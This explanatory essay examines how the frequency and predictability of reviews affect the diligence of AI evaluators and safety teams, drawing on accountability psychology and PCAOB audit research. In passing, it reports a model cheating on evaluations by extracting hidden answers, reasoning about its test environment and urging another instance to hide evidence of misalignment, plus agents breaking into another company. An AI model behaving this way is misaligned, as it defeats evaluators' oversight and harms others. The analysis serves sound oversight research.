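# How the frequency and predictability of scrutiny affect the diligence of AI auditors and safety teams

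## Auditors, safety teams and what diligence means

AI developers, outside organisations and government institutes employ people to look for faults in AI systems and report what they find. Regulators and the public rely on those reports, mostly without any way to repeat the work behind them. The subject here is whether these people take more care when they expect someone to examine their work, and what changes when such examinations are rare or predictable. Researchers have long studied this question in financial auditing, environmental and health inspection, tax enforcement and psychology experiments. AI evaluation is a young profession, so most of what can be said about it has to come from those older fields.

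Suppose an evaluator has a few days to judge a new model before its release. She has run the model as an agent, which works through a task in a loop using tools such as a web browser or a code executor. Each run has left a transcript of the model's reasoning, its commands and the computer's output. Somebody has to read these because the model may have passed a task by cheating or failed one because it refused to try. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) work through an example with 1,247 transcripts. Several of these researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI or METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They say reading every transcript in a large dataset is impractical and advise taking a sample. They also warn that people are often tempted to rush or skip the manual reading. If the evaluator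 skims, her report may look the same as if she had read carefully, and nobody else may ever open the transcripts.

That reading can greatly affect an evaluation's result. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. But a reader who missed the cheating would have arrived at the last figure without knowing anything was wrong.

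Evaluators also have little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model but got four. Under a standard adopted by several evaluation organisations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Investigators can be just as rushed after an incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Redwood Research, which supplied one of the three, they had over a thousand unredacted transcripts to analyse. If they had divided these evenly and worked all six days, each would have had to read more than 55 a day. But OpenAI gave them unusually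 high rate limits so that they could analyse the material quickly.

### Two layers of scrutiny

A safety team works inside a developer and tests, monitors or approves its systems. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes an account of one such team's routine from Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes alongside a model. The team drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests and had another model grade them for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A researcher then reviewed the grader's responses wherever it had flagged something. The team found no explicit sandbagging. Readers of the system card can't easily tell how closely the researcher looked.

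"AI auditor" here means a person or body outside the developer that tests its systems or verifies its safety claims, such as METR or SecureBio. People in the field more often say "evaluator". Some auditors have lately become embedded assessors, who work inside a developer for an extended period with some of the access its employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team in October, and OpenAI named four such assessors in November. Government institutes also write rules for evaluation work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, for instance, requires people who build evaluations to submit a log file as evidence of quality checks, and asks them to check further logs by hand for tool failures and similar problems. A log file is evidence that a run took place, but not of how attentively anyone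 read the log.

Scrutiny here takes two forms, audits and reviews, which are easily confused. An audit is an examination of a developer, its systems or its safety practices by someone outside the team responsible for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition that requires deep access to non-public information, but there too the auditor examines the developer. A review is an examination of the work of the auditors or the safety staff themselves. For example, METR conducts an audit when it tests a model, and someone who re-reads METR's transcripts to check whether it classified the model's cheating correctly is conducting a review. The question of diligence mostly concerns reviews, but it also concerns audits insofar as they change how safety staff behave.

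An external review can be both an auditor's own work and a check on the work of a safety team. In early 2026 Anthropic's staff wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage their work, and METR (2026) reviewed it twice, in versions dated 11 February and 3 March. METR advised readers to go by its review of the February version, which covered the report as METR first received it. For another Anthropic document, METR obtained a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions about specific passages, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Staff who write such a report can expect at least two critical readers. It is less clear what scrutiny METR's own staff can expect. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American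 Scientists proposed that evaluators share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality, which would amount to a review of the auditors.

### Diligence and its measures

Diligence means the care and effort a person puts into finding faults and reporting them truthfully. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers rely on things they can count, each of which can mislead.

Hours are the easiest measure of diligence to record, but in a case described by Dubois and colleagues, more hours would have achieved little. Their model had done unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises, and some low-scoring transcripts suggested that this was because the agent sometimes declined a key step as too dangerous or stopped halfway. To see how common this was, they searched all the model's messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others,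 because models refuse in varied language and some transcripts contained a plain refusal with none of those phrases. An evaluator who spent another week rereading the search results would have logged far more hours without finding any of the missed refusals.

The number of faults found is a better measure of diligence, but it also depends on how many faults there were. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software, but that doesn't show that its reviewers had become more careful. A low count is even harder to interpret, because the model may be sound, the reviewer may be lazy, or the model may be hiding its misconduct. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, since they might have learned to evade detection. Researchers avoid this problem when they know the number of faults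 beforehand, usually because they planted them.

That leaves the truth of the report, which is what the public actually needs. To establish it someone must repeat part of the work, and this costs time and access. Truth also depends on more than care, since an evaluator can find a fault and play it down. California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they must be "careful", since they hope the companies will give them access again. "Careful" in that sentence means nearly the opposite of diligent. An evaluator may also lack the freedom to publish. METR notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and that readers should therefore not take its evaluation for robust formal oversight. (METR adds that OpenAI's review led it to change no conclusions.)

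### Frequency and predictability

Frequency can mean the number of reviews in a period or the chance that any one piece of work is reviewed, and the first can be high while the second is low. Suppose our evaluator reads 1,000 transcripts a month and misjudges 20 of them, and a reviewer re-reads ten at random each month. Despite twelve reviews a year, each misjudged transcript has only a 1% chance of being re-read. The chance that a given review finds at least one error is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and the chance of finding at least one over a full year is about 91%. Whether the evaluator feels watched will depend on which of these numbers she has in mind, and on what happens to her when the reviewer finds an error.

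Predictability is how well the person under review can foresee it, and it has three forms.

A safety team that knows its own launch date can usually guess when outsiders will be looking. METR, for example, published its evaluation of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise that METR designed to repeat periodically, without tying it to public releases. This makes launch dates a weaker guide to when scrutiny will come, though staff can still predict the date if the interval is regular.

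An evaluator may be able to predict the *target*, meaning which piece of work the reviewer will check. Dubois and colleagues suggest which transcripts people who read AI logs should examine more closely, such as runs that came near the token limit or successes with suspiciously few steps. If a reviewer of evaluators followed the same published advice, the evaluator would know which of her transcripts to read carefully and which she could safely skim. She couldn't predict this if the reviewer picked transcripts at random.

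An evaluator may also foresee the *content* of a review, meaning what it will test. SecureBio guards against developers having this kind of foresight in its own audits. It keeps a set of tasks that it shares with no outside party, and compares a model's performance on these with its performance on the rest. The equivalent check on an evaluator would be to slip a transcript with a known fault in among the real ones.

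Frequency and predictability vary independently. A reviewer who comes every March 1 visits as often as one who comes on a random day each year, but only the fixed date lets the evaluator wait until just before the review to put their work in order.

### Motive and attention

An evaluator may miss a fault because she had no reason to look harder. Careful reading would have taken an evening, and nobody would have known the difference. Or she may have meant to catch it, but her attention lapsed after 300 uneventful transcripts. The two problems have different remedies. The prospect of a review gives her a reason to read carefully, but it's much less obvious that it keeps her alert through hundreds of transcripts.

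One could try to tell whether an evaluator misses faults for lack of motive by announcing that a colleague will re-read a particular batch. If she then finds faults she used to miss, she probably lacked motive. If she misses as many as before, urging her to try harder won't help, and one should look at the length of her shifts, the number of readers or the method. The keyword search above would have failed however conscientious the person using it was. The test isn't clean, since expecting a second reading might also sharpen her attention. It also assumes that she had enough time. SecureBio reduced the scope of its Astra assessment to fit the agreed window, and reviewing its staff more often would not have given them more time.

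### Why financial auditors are the closest comparison

In 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee financial auditors. It registers the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, sets auditing standards and inspects the firms' work. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and review the working papers, which record what the auditors tested and concluded. The PCAOB publishes reports on the deficiencies it finds, and it can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. By default, the law requires it to inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least every three years.

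Financial auditing closely resembles AI auditing in the respects that matter here. A financial auditor verifies a company's claims from records the public can't see, usually depends on that company for the engagement, and signs a report that outsiders must take largely on trust. The PCAOB inspects some firms more often than others, and only some audits, so researchers can compare auditors' work under different levels of scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

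Accountants check a company's books against detailed rules, whereas Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors as nascent. A reviewer who wants to say that an AI auditor did too little therefore has fewer rules to cite. Unlike a ledger, an AI model can also react to being examined. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. The nearest accounting equivalent is a company that falsifies its books, and financial auditors have always found fraud harder to catch than error.

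### Direct evidence on AI evaluators

A direct test would be to tell a randomly chosen group of evaluators that a colleague will re-read their transcripts, tell the others nothing, and compare how many planted faults each group finds. Such evidence on AI auditors or safety teams appears to be very scarce and may not exist yet.

Researchers have studied AI auditors, but to answer questions other than how scrutiny affects their diligence. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) examined how AI assistance changes an auditor's work within a session, and how four e-commerce practitioners would interpret and verify the resulting records. Other people did review the auditor's work, then, but the purpose was to improve a tool. The interviews for *Audit Cards* (2025) included third-party evaluators and dealt with what an evaluation report should disclose. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026)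 cites field scans which found that auditors lack shared standards, tools and legal protection. These findings describe the conditions auditors work under, but not how hard they work or who they expect to see the work.

The experiment would not be easy to run. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, so a trial would have few participants, many of whom would know each other and might well guess its purpose. Confidentiality would also limit what could be published. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which drew on interviews, restricts the detail it gives about each organisation's practices so that readers can't identify the participants. For now, evaluators' own disclosures are some of the most concrete information available. SecureBio, for example, commits to stating the access window it had for each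 assessment, which shows the most time its staff could have spent with the model but not what they did in that time.

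## Does expecting to answer for one's work make people more careful?

Without an experiment on AI evaluators, we start with psychology. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have compared people who are told they will have to explain their judgments with people who expect no questions. Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to justify one's work to someone who can reward or penalise it. Accountability doesn't reliably make people careful. Philip Tetlock, who ran many of these experiments, told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment and that the useful ones take careful design.

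Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* to work out when accountability helps. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if they believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and about how they reached their judgment, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

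Most of these conditions make sense if one imagines an evaluator preparing to talk to her reviewer. If he has never read an agent transcript, she can satisfy him with a fluent account of a batch she only skimmed. If he only wants to know that the report went out on time, she will focus on meeting the deadline. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, give the extreme case of forecasters who answer to an audience that rewards humour. They would have a reason to write funny comments, but this would not improve their accuracy.

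Legitimacy matters because people resist scrutiny they think is improper. According to Tetlock's review, some respond by insisting on their opinions more strongly, and others stop putting effort into the task. A safety researcher who believes an outside auditor has come to collect embarrassing quotes might defend a shaky result more strongly than it deserves, or hand over the minimum and stop thinking about it.

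### Known and unknown audiences

The reason for keeping the audience's views unknown is less obvious. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested this by asking 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment. They promised some participants complete anonymity. They told the others that they would have to justify their opinions on tape to another participant. They described this person to some as liberal and to others as conservative, and gave the rest no description. Everyone spent five minutes per issue writing down their thoughts, either before or after marking their position on a set of scales.

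The researchers scored these thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric got a 1. Someone who was "of two minds", because some crimes are terrible but courts make mistakes, got a 3.

| Whom participants expected to face | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
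| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote before taking a position, only those facing an audience whose politics they didn't know thought in clearly more complex ways than the anonymous group. They couldn't tell which objections would come, so they had to consider several. People who knew the other person's politics had the easier option of agreeing. On a seven-point scale where higher meant more liberal, the anonymous group averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal 5.49 and those expecting a conservative 4.37.

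Politeness probably explains some of the participants' shift towards their audience's views. Tetlock told Beck about "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards their audience and snap back once it has gone. But participants expecting a liberal audience also wrote fewer conservative thoughts in their private notes, 0.49 per issue compared with 0.78 in the anonymous group. When Tetlock and colleagues adjusted for what people had written, the shift in attitudes shrank but didn't disappear. So the participants seem to have partly persuaded themselves of their audience's view. This is worse in a reviewer than flattery, because a reviewer who has persuaded herself will give the same answer in an anonymous survey.

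These scores measure how people think, though, and views on capital punishment can't be marked right or wrong. Even the best group averaged only about 2, below the level at which a person clearly weighs two sides. Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier experiments that come closer to measuring accuracy, in which accountable people were less overconfident when predicting other people's behaviour and more willing to revise a first impression after contrary evidence. That willingness to revise would help someone reading transcripts, who may be tempted after 50 clean ones in a row to assume the next is clean too.

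Being accountable to an audience whose views are unknown doesn't always make people more careful. *The social context of accountability*, a thesis on performance ratings, had 191 women rate an interviewer's work. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, some expected a reward for ratings close to the true scores, and half heard that a supervisor had already judged the interviewer negatively. Accountable raters who knew the supervisor's opinion gave lower ratings, and the overall level of those ratings was less accurate. Contrary to expectation, accountable raters who didn't know the supervisor's opinion didn't think harder or rate more accurately.

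Experienced professionals also respond to what their audience wants. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting in which staff from several agencies discussed advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

The experiments above only concern what people know about the audience, not when a review will happen, so they can't show whether surprise reviews make anyone more careful. An evaluator might know that her reviewer comes every Monday but not what he thinks of the model, or she might know his opinion but not when he will come.

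### Taking a position too early

In the right-hand column of the table, accountability made thinking less complex among people who had already marked their positions. They used the writing time to justify those positions, and did so more if they expected to face someone. People who had taken a position anonymously wrote thoughts about as complex as those of people who hadn't yet taken one. Committing to a position apparently limited people's thinking only when they expected to have to defend it.

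Telling people about a review before they start work, as is usually advised, may not be enough. Every accountable participant in this experiment knew about the conversation from the start, but they differed in whether they had stated a position before thinking it through. An evaluator who has known for weeks that a colleague will re-read her transcripts can still commit herself too early by telling the team on the first morning that the model looks fine. After that, a transcript that contradicts her is also evidence that she spoke too soon.

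Past approvals could have the same effect over longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which decision-makers who had backed a failing policy were most likely to put more resources into it when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. A safety team that approved one model and then finds the same weakness in its successor is in a similar position, because reporting it invites questions about the earlier approval.

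Evaluators should write down their observations before their verdict if they don't know what the audience wants. When participants did know, those who wrote down their thoughts before stating a position shifted their views towards the audience's, perhaps because they had time to imagine its arguments. Those who stated their position straight away showed no significant shift, but then spent their effort defending it. Changing the order of the work therefore can't fully make up for an audience whose wishes are obvious.

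### Answering for the method or for the result

A reviewer can hold an evaluator accountable for how she did the work, such as how she read the transcripts (process accountability), or for the result, such as whether she found the faults in them (outcome accountability).

Psychologists have mostly preferred process accountability to outcome accountability. Pressure for results can make people anxious and defensive without showing them how to do better. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) as evidence that outcome accountability can dampen complex thinking. They also quote Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's comparison of it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, who presumably already wants to get one.

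The advantage of process accountability depends on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) report three studies in which people judged cases from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when each cue simply added to or subtracted from the answer, but not when the meaning of one cue depended on another. The researchers argue that having to justify a method improves step-by-step analysis but not the ability to recognise a case from its resemblance to earlier ones.

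Reviewers can score some signs in a transcript separately and add up the points. A reviewer could give one point for a run that ended near its token limit and another for a failed tool call, and she would probably apply such a list more consistently if she had to explain her method. Cheating is often harder to score this way, because an evaluator can check every item on the list and still miss what the items mean in combination. A very short solution may be innocent on an easy task but suspicious on a hard one, and reading a file called "tests" may be good practice or a way of copying the answers, depending on the instructions.

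Chang and colleagues ran a much larger and longer comparison. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 people forecast geopolitical events, choosing from 137 questions such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. All of them took a 90-minute forecasting course. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, their process or an equal mix of the two.

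Half of the process score was based on behaviour that had been associated with accuracy in previous years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, forecasters outside the experiment rated each person's written reasoning. Participants knew roughly how the score worked but not which behaviours counted, so they couldn't raise it simply by clicking on more links.

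The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which sums the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. On a yes-or-no question it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Someone who gives 75% to an event that then occurs scores 0.125 (0.25² + 0.25²), and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. For individual forecasters, the difference between the outcome and process groups was smaller and appeared on only one of two accuracy measures.

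Rewarding forecasters for following guidelines produced worse forecasts than rewarding them for accuracy, even though people in every group who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who answer for results feel freer to experiment and drop what doesn't work, which matters when the world keeps changing. AI evaluators also face changing conditions, because a method that caught last year's model cheating may fail on this year's. Inspecting their paperwork may therefore be a poor way to review them.

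Process accountability did have one clear benefit, in that people who had to show their reasoning taught others more. When other forecasters read the process group's explanations, they changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's explanations. These changes improved accuracy in 85% of cases, whichever group wrote the explanation. An auditor whose report has to inform a regulator also needs to write explanations that others can learn from.

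Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe how process accountability can become a ritual. The intelligence analysts they write about may spend so much effort looking rigorous to their superiors that they have less left for the countries they study. Colleagues can also approve one another's work as a mutual favour. In AI evaluation, the equivalent would be reviewers logging that they opened every transcript when they all know that nobody checks whether they read any.

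Outcome accountability also has weaknesses. Tetlock and Mellers mention managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to keep earnings rising, at a cost to the firm. An evaluator scored on her share of correct verdicts could similarly fill her report with tests for harmless behaviours that any model would pass.

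A larger problem is that the outcome of an evaluation may never become known. Chang's forecasters received accuracy scores about three times a month, whereas a verdict that a model won't sabotage its developer may stay untested for years. A correct warning can also look wrong because someone acted on it. Suppose an evaluator warns that a model leaks passwords, and the developer fixes it before release. A year later, no passwords have leaked and her warning looks like a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers call such cases self-negating prophecies. A reviewer can avoid the problem by planting faults for the evaluator to find.

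Evaluators who use automated tools have an additional reason to prefer process accountability. If a safety team reads only the transcripts that a model grader flags, a team member who answers for process can say that she ran the approved grader. If she also answers for faults the grader missed, she has a reason to read some of the transcripts it passed. This is an inference, but it is consistent with a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), cited by Chang and colleagues, in which people who answered for outcomes improvised better when conditions changed than people who answered for process.

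### Finding more faults without seeing better

Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain misconduct. An evaluator flags 40, and 12 of those are real cases. Her manager then says he will hold her responsible for anything she misses, so next time she flags 150, and 17 are real. She has found five more cases, but she may have become more willing to call a transcript suspicious without reading any more carefully.

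Tetlock and Mellers argue that pressure can't help analysts judge whether a country is building nuclear weapons when the evidence looks the same either way. It can only change which mistakes they make. Analysts will accept many false alarms if they fear missing a weapons programme, and will miss more programmes if they fear raising false alarms.

Anyone testing whether review improves diligence would therefore have to count false alarms as well as faults found. More flags aren't necessarily a bad result, since a missed act of sabotage may do far more harm than an hour spent on a harmless transcript. But somebody has to read the extra 110 transcripts, and a reader who is short of time may start to dismiss flags without looking.

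### When scrutiny makes judgment worse

In *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*, Bhaskar modelled a laboratory game on the PCAOB's inspections of financial auditors. The analysis covers 96 undergraduates who each played an auditor with two clients over 20 rounds. In each round, one client had a 20% chance of misstated accounts and the other had a 40% chance. Students could spend up to six units of effort across the two clients, and more effort made them more likely to detect a misstatement. They then approved or rejected each client's accounts.

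About half of the students faced inspections. Each round had a 50% chance of an inspection, and 95% of inspections fell on the riskier client, so audits of that client had a 47.5% chance of inspection, compared with 2.5% for the safer client. Students paid a penalty if the inspected audit showed too little effort, and they knew that the experimenter would read everyone's penalties aloud at the end.

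Inspections made students work harder on the riskier client, where average effort rose from 2.54 units to 3.38. On the safer client it fell from 2.40 to 2.27, a difference that could easily be chance. Bhaskar set the payoffs to make three units the most profitable choice with or without inspections, so money alone doesn't explain the increase.

The harm appeared in how students responded to warnings that a client's accounts were misstated. Each warning was 90% likely to be right. Students who rejected the accounts lost 500 points. Students who approved them lost 6,000 points if the approval was wrong and someone discovered it, and nothing otherwise. A wrong approval had a 50% chance of being discovered, so ignoring a warning lost a student 2,700 points on average (0.9 × 0.5 × 6,000). Students without inspections ignored 7.3% of these warnings about the safer client, and students with inspections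 ignored 15.1%.

That comparison just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064). But students in the inspected group also ignored warnings about the safer client more often than warnings about the riskier one, for which the rate was 9.1% (p = 0.013). In a preliminary study with 44 participants, inspections had a bigger effect for the safer client, raising the rate of ignored warnings from 2.4% to 19.3%.

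Bhaskar attributes this to anxiety, suggesting that worried students focus on whatever the inspectors are likely to examine and have less attention left for everything else. Students who felt more pressure over the riskier client reported feeling more nervous, and nervous students ignored more warnings. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because Bhaskar measured nervousness with a single question after the last round.

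When Bhaskar ran a version of the experiment with a looser limit on effort, the results suggested that the harm occurs mainly when auditors are stretched. AI auditors often are. SecureBio, for example, had four days with Astra. If a team expects a reviewer to go through its hacking tests in detail but barely glance at its manipulation tests, the experiment suggests that the team might dismiss a warning sign in the manipulation results even after someone had noticed it. Professional evaluators may handle pressure better than undergraduates in an hour-long game, but they also have more to lose from a bad review.

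Other research describes milder drawbacks. Tetlock and Mellers cite an experiment in which accountable people were more easily distracted by evidence that had little bearing on the question. An auditor who expects to defend her judgment may want to account for everything in a transcript, including a strange joke that has nothing to do with whether the model cheated. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) reviews workplace studies that link accountability to both tension and job satisfaction. Similarly, participants in the 1989 experiment who expected a conversation felt more nervous than the anonymous group but reported having more fun.

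### How long the effect lasts

Most of this evidence comes from people who took part only once, whereas an evaluator may work under the same review arrangement for years. Bhaskar's game lasted about an hour, and the pattern of effort in its final round matched the average over all 20 rounds, so the effect did last through an hour of repetition.

Chang and colleagues criticise earlier research for its short duration, and their ten-month tournament is the best evidence here on how the effects of accountability change over time. Individual forecasters in the outcome and process groups did about equally well on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones, a difference that a single-session experiment could have missed.

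The tournament is less informative about whether accountability of any kind keeps people careful for ten months. A separate group without accountability did much worse than a group that answered for outcomes, with Brier scores of 0.411 and 0.282. But these figures are averages over the season, so they don't show whether the gap widened or narrowed. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that the groups were poorly matched. The unaccountable forecasters had no training, though a separate comparison suggests that this made little difference. They also received no feedback on how their forecasts turned out, and that alone may have made them do worse.

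Workplace research might fill this gap, but Hall and colleagues describe its results as mixed. They stress that behaviour depends on how accountable a person feels, which can differ between two people under the same formal rules. They also report the criticism that researchers have focused too much on single events and too little on the history between a person and those they answer to.

Accountability is useful when an evaluator doesn't know her reviewer's views, and repeated reviews by the same person could gradually remove that condition. After six monthly reviews, she knows that he worries about cyberattacks, finds sandbagging far-fetched and likes short reports. She can then satisfy him without anticipating every objection. She would learn his preferences sooner if reviews were more frequent, unless different people carried them out.

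### A safety researcher before a launch

Suppose a researcher on a developer's safety team must say whether a model's results on sabotage tests permit its release in ten days. She has known from the start that the head of research will question her. He understands the tests, has a legitimate reason to ask and wants to know how she reached her conclusion. This meets almost every condition in Lerner and Tetlock's review, but she knows which answer he is hoping for.

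In the 1989 experiment, knowing the audience's views removed most of the benefit of accountability. Judging by that result, she would lean towards approving the release, partly because fewer objections would occur to her. She could do so without lying or feeling that she was giving in. The participants shifted their opinions for a stranger they expected to meet once, while her manager influences her pay and her next project.

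On the other hand, people can easily move a mark on an attitude scale, whereas she has test results in front of her. If the model plainly deleted its logs in 40 runs, her manager's hopes won't change that number. They are more likely to influence the judgments behind such numbers, such as whether an ambiguous deletion was sabotage or routine tidying. These judgments can matter a great deal, as they did in METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

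Making her independent of management would remove some of the pull, but Tetlock and Mellers see risks at both extremes. Intelligence analysts who depend completely on politicians may fear bringing them bad news. Analysts who answer only to each other may start writing for each other, like academics, and lose touch with the decisions their work is meant to inform. A safety team cut off from the people who build and release models could have the same problem.

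She could also answer to an outside auditor. This would help most if she couldn't guess the auditor's view, but she probably can, since outside auditors have a reputation for caution. She might then look for wording that neither her manager nor the auditor would object to, without reading the transcripts more carefully. Tetlock told Beck that people outside the laboratory deal with several audiences at once, and that this makes it hard to extrapolate from his experiments.

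In the thesis on performance ratings, knowing the supervisor's opinion didn't make raters think less carefully if they expected both to justify their ratings and to earn a reward for accuracy. This is encouraging, but the finding was unexpected and comes from a single experiment, so it needs repeating. For the safety researcher, the equivalent would be to explain her method to a reviewer who had also hidden some known acts of sabotage among her transcripts. The reviewer could then judge her accuracy by how many she found, however much her manager wanted the release.

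## How the frequency of reviews changes effort

In most of the experiments so far, people knew in advance whether they would have to answer for their work. In a job, a review is usually uncertain, and someone tempted to cut corners will care how likely it is. A short calculation gives the probability of review at which cutting corners stops being worthwhile.

### When careful work pays

An evaluator who cares only about her own time can save *c* hours by skimming a batch of transcripts instead of reading it. A reviewer looks at the batch with probability *p*, and if he looks, he exposes the skimming with probability *d*. If she is exposed, she loses *L*, which can also be measured in hours because she may have to redo the batch, explain herself to the client and look for new work.

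Skimming saves her *c* hours for certain and costs her *pdL* hours on average. Careful work is at least as good for her when *pdL* ≥ *c*, which means

*p* ≥ *c* / (*dL*).

Skimming saves an auditor time on average only if the probability of review is below a threshold. Suppose skimming saves 40 hours, a review exposes it half the time, and the auditor loses 400 hours if exposed. The threshold is then 40 / (0.5 × 400) = 0.2. If the reviewer checks one batch in ten, the auditor saves 40 hours by skimming and loses 20 on average, so she skims. At one batch in five, the average loss equals the 40 hours saved.

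The threshold depends heavily on how good the review is:

| Chance that a review exposes skimming (*d*) | Chance of review needed (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.05 | Even certain review is too little |

Scheduling a few more reviews won't deter skimming if each review is unlikely to detect it. If *d*, the chance that a review detects skimming, is 0.1, then raising *p*, the chance of review, from 20% to 30% increases the average loss from 8 hours to 12, still far below the 40 hours that skimming saves. Doubling *d* would help as much as doubling *p*, and might be easier if the reviewer currently checks only that the log files exist.

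*PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (Liu and Matsuno, 2026) derives a condition of the same form for financial auditors, but allows for inspectors who also criticise careful work. An auditor then cares about how much her effort reduces her chance of criticism, and she has no reason to be careful if inspectors criticise careful and careless work equally often. Suppose a reviewer criticises 50% of skimmed batches and 30% of carefully read ones. Reading carefully lowers the evaluator's risk by only 20 percentage points, so *d* is effectively 0.2 and the threshold rises to 50%.

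A reviewer who takes a random sample may not need to read much. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the evaluator misjudges 20 of 1,000 transcripts, this time because she skimmed. If the reviewer re-reads ten and recognises half of the misjudged ones he comes across, he has about a 9.6% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If she loses 400 hours when he catches even one, she loses 38 hours on average, just under the 40 she saves by skimming. If he re-read eleven, her average loss would exceed the saving. But a fair reviewer might well treat a single misjudged transcript as an honest mistake, and he would then need a larger sample to show that she had skimmed.

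The calculation leaves out pride in one's work and fear of embarrassment. Bhaskar's students worked harder under inspection although the payoffs gave them no reason to, so narrow self-interest can't be the whole explanation. The calculation is still useful because it predicts that a few more reviews shouldn't change what a self-interested person does unless they take the review rate across the threshold. Across a profession, effort should rise more gradually, because people differ in how much time they would save and how much they have to lose.

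### Yearly and three-yearly inspections

Because the PCAOB inspects larger accounting firms more often, researchers can compare firms inspected every year with those inspected every three years. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* (Tanyi and Litt, 2017) makes this comparison with data from 2000 to 2011. It excludes the four largest firms, which would otherwise have dominated the yearly group.

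Tanyi and Litt had no direct measure of how carefully the auditors worked, so they used three indirect ones. They counted misstatements in the clients' accounts, since a good audit should prevent them. They also counted clients whose earnings only just met or beat analysts' forecasts, since these companies may have adjusted their books to get there. Finally, they measured how often auditors issued a going-concern opinion, a warning that the client may not survive. Auditors may hesitate to give this warning because clients dislike it.

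Before inspections began, the clients of larger and smaller firms didn't differ significantly on any of these measures. From 2004 onwards, clients of firms inspected every year were less likely to misstate their accounts or to just meet or beat a forecast. Going-concern opinions were about equally common in both groups overall, but firms inspected every year issued more of them to clients in financial distress. Clients of these firms also paid higher fees, which would make sense if the auditors worked more hours.

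The main weakness of the comparison is that the firms inspected yearly have more clients. Larger firms may have better training, more specialists or more to lose from a scandal. The two groups' similarity before 2004 makes it less likely that such differences explain the whole result. But the law that created the PCAOB also imposed other new requirements on companies and their auditors, and larger firms may have adapted to these faster.

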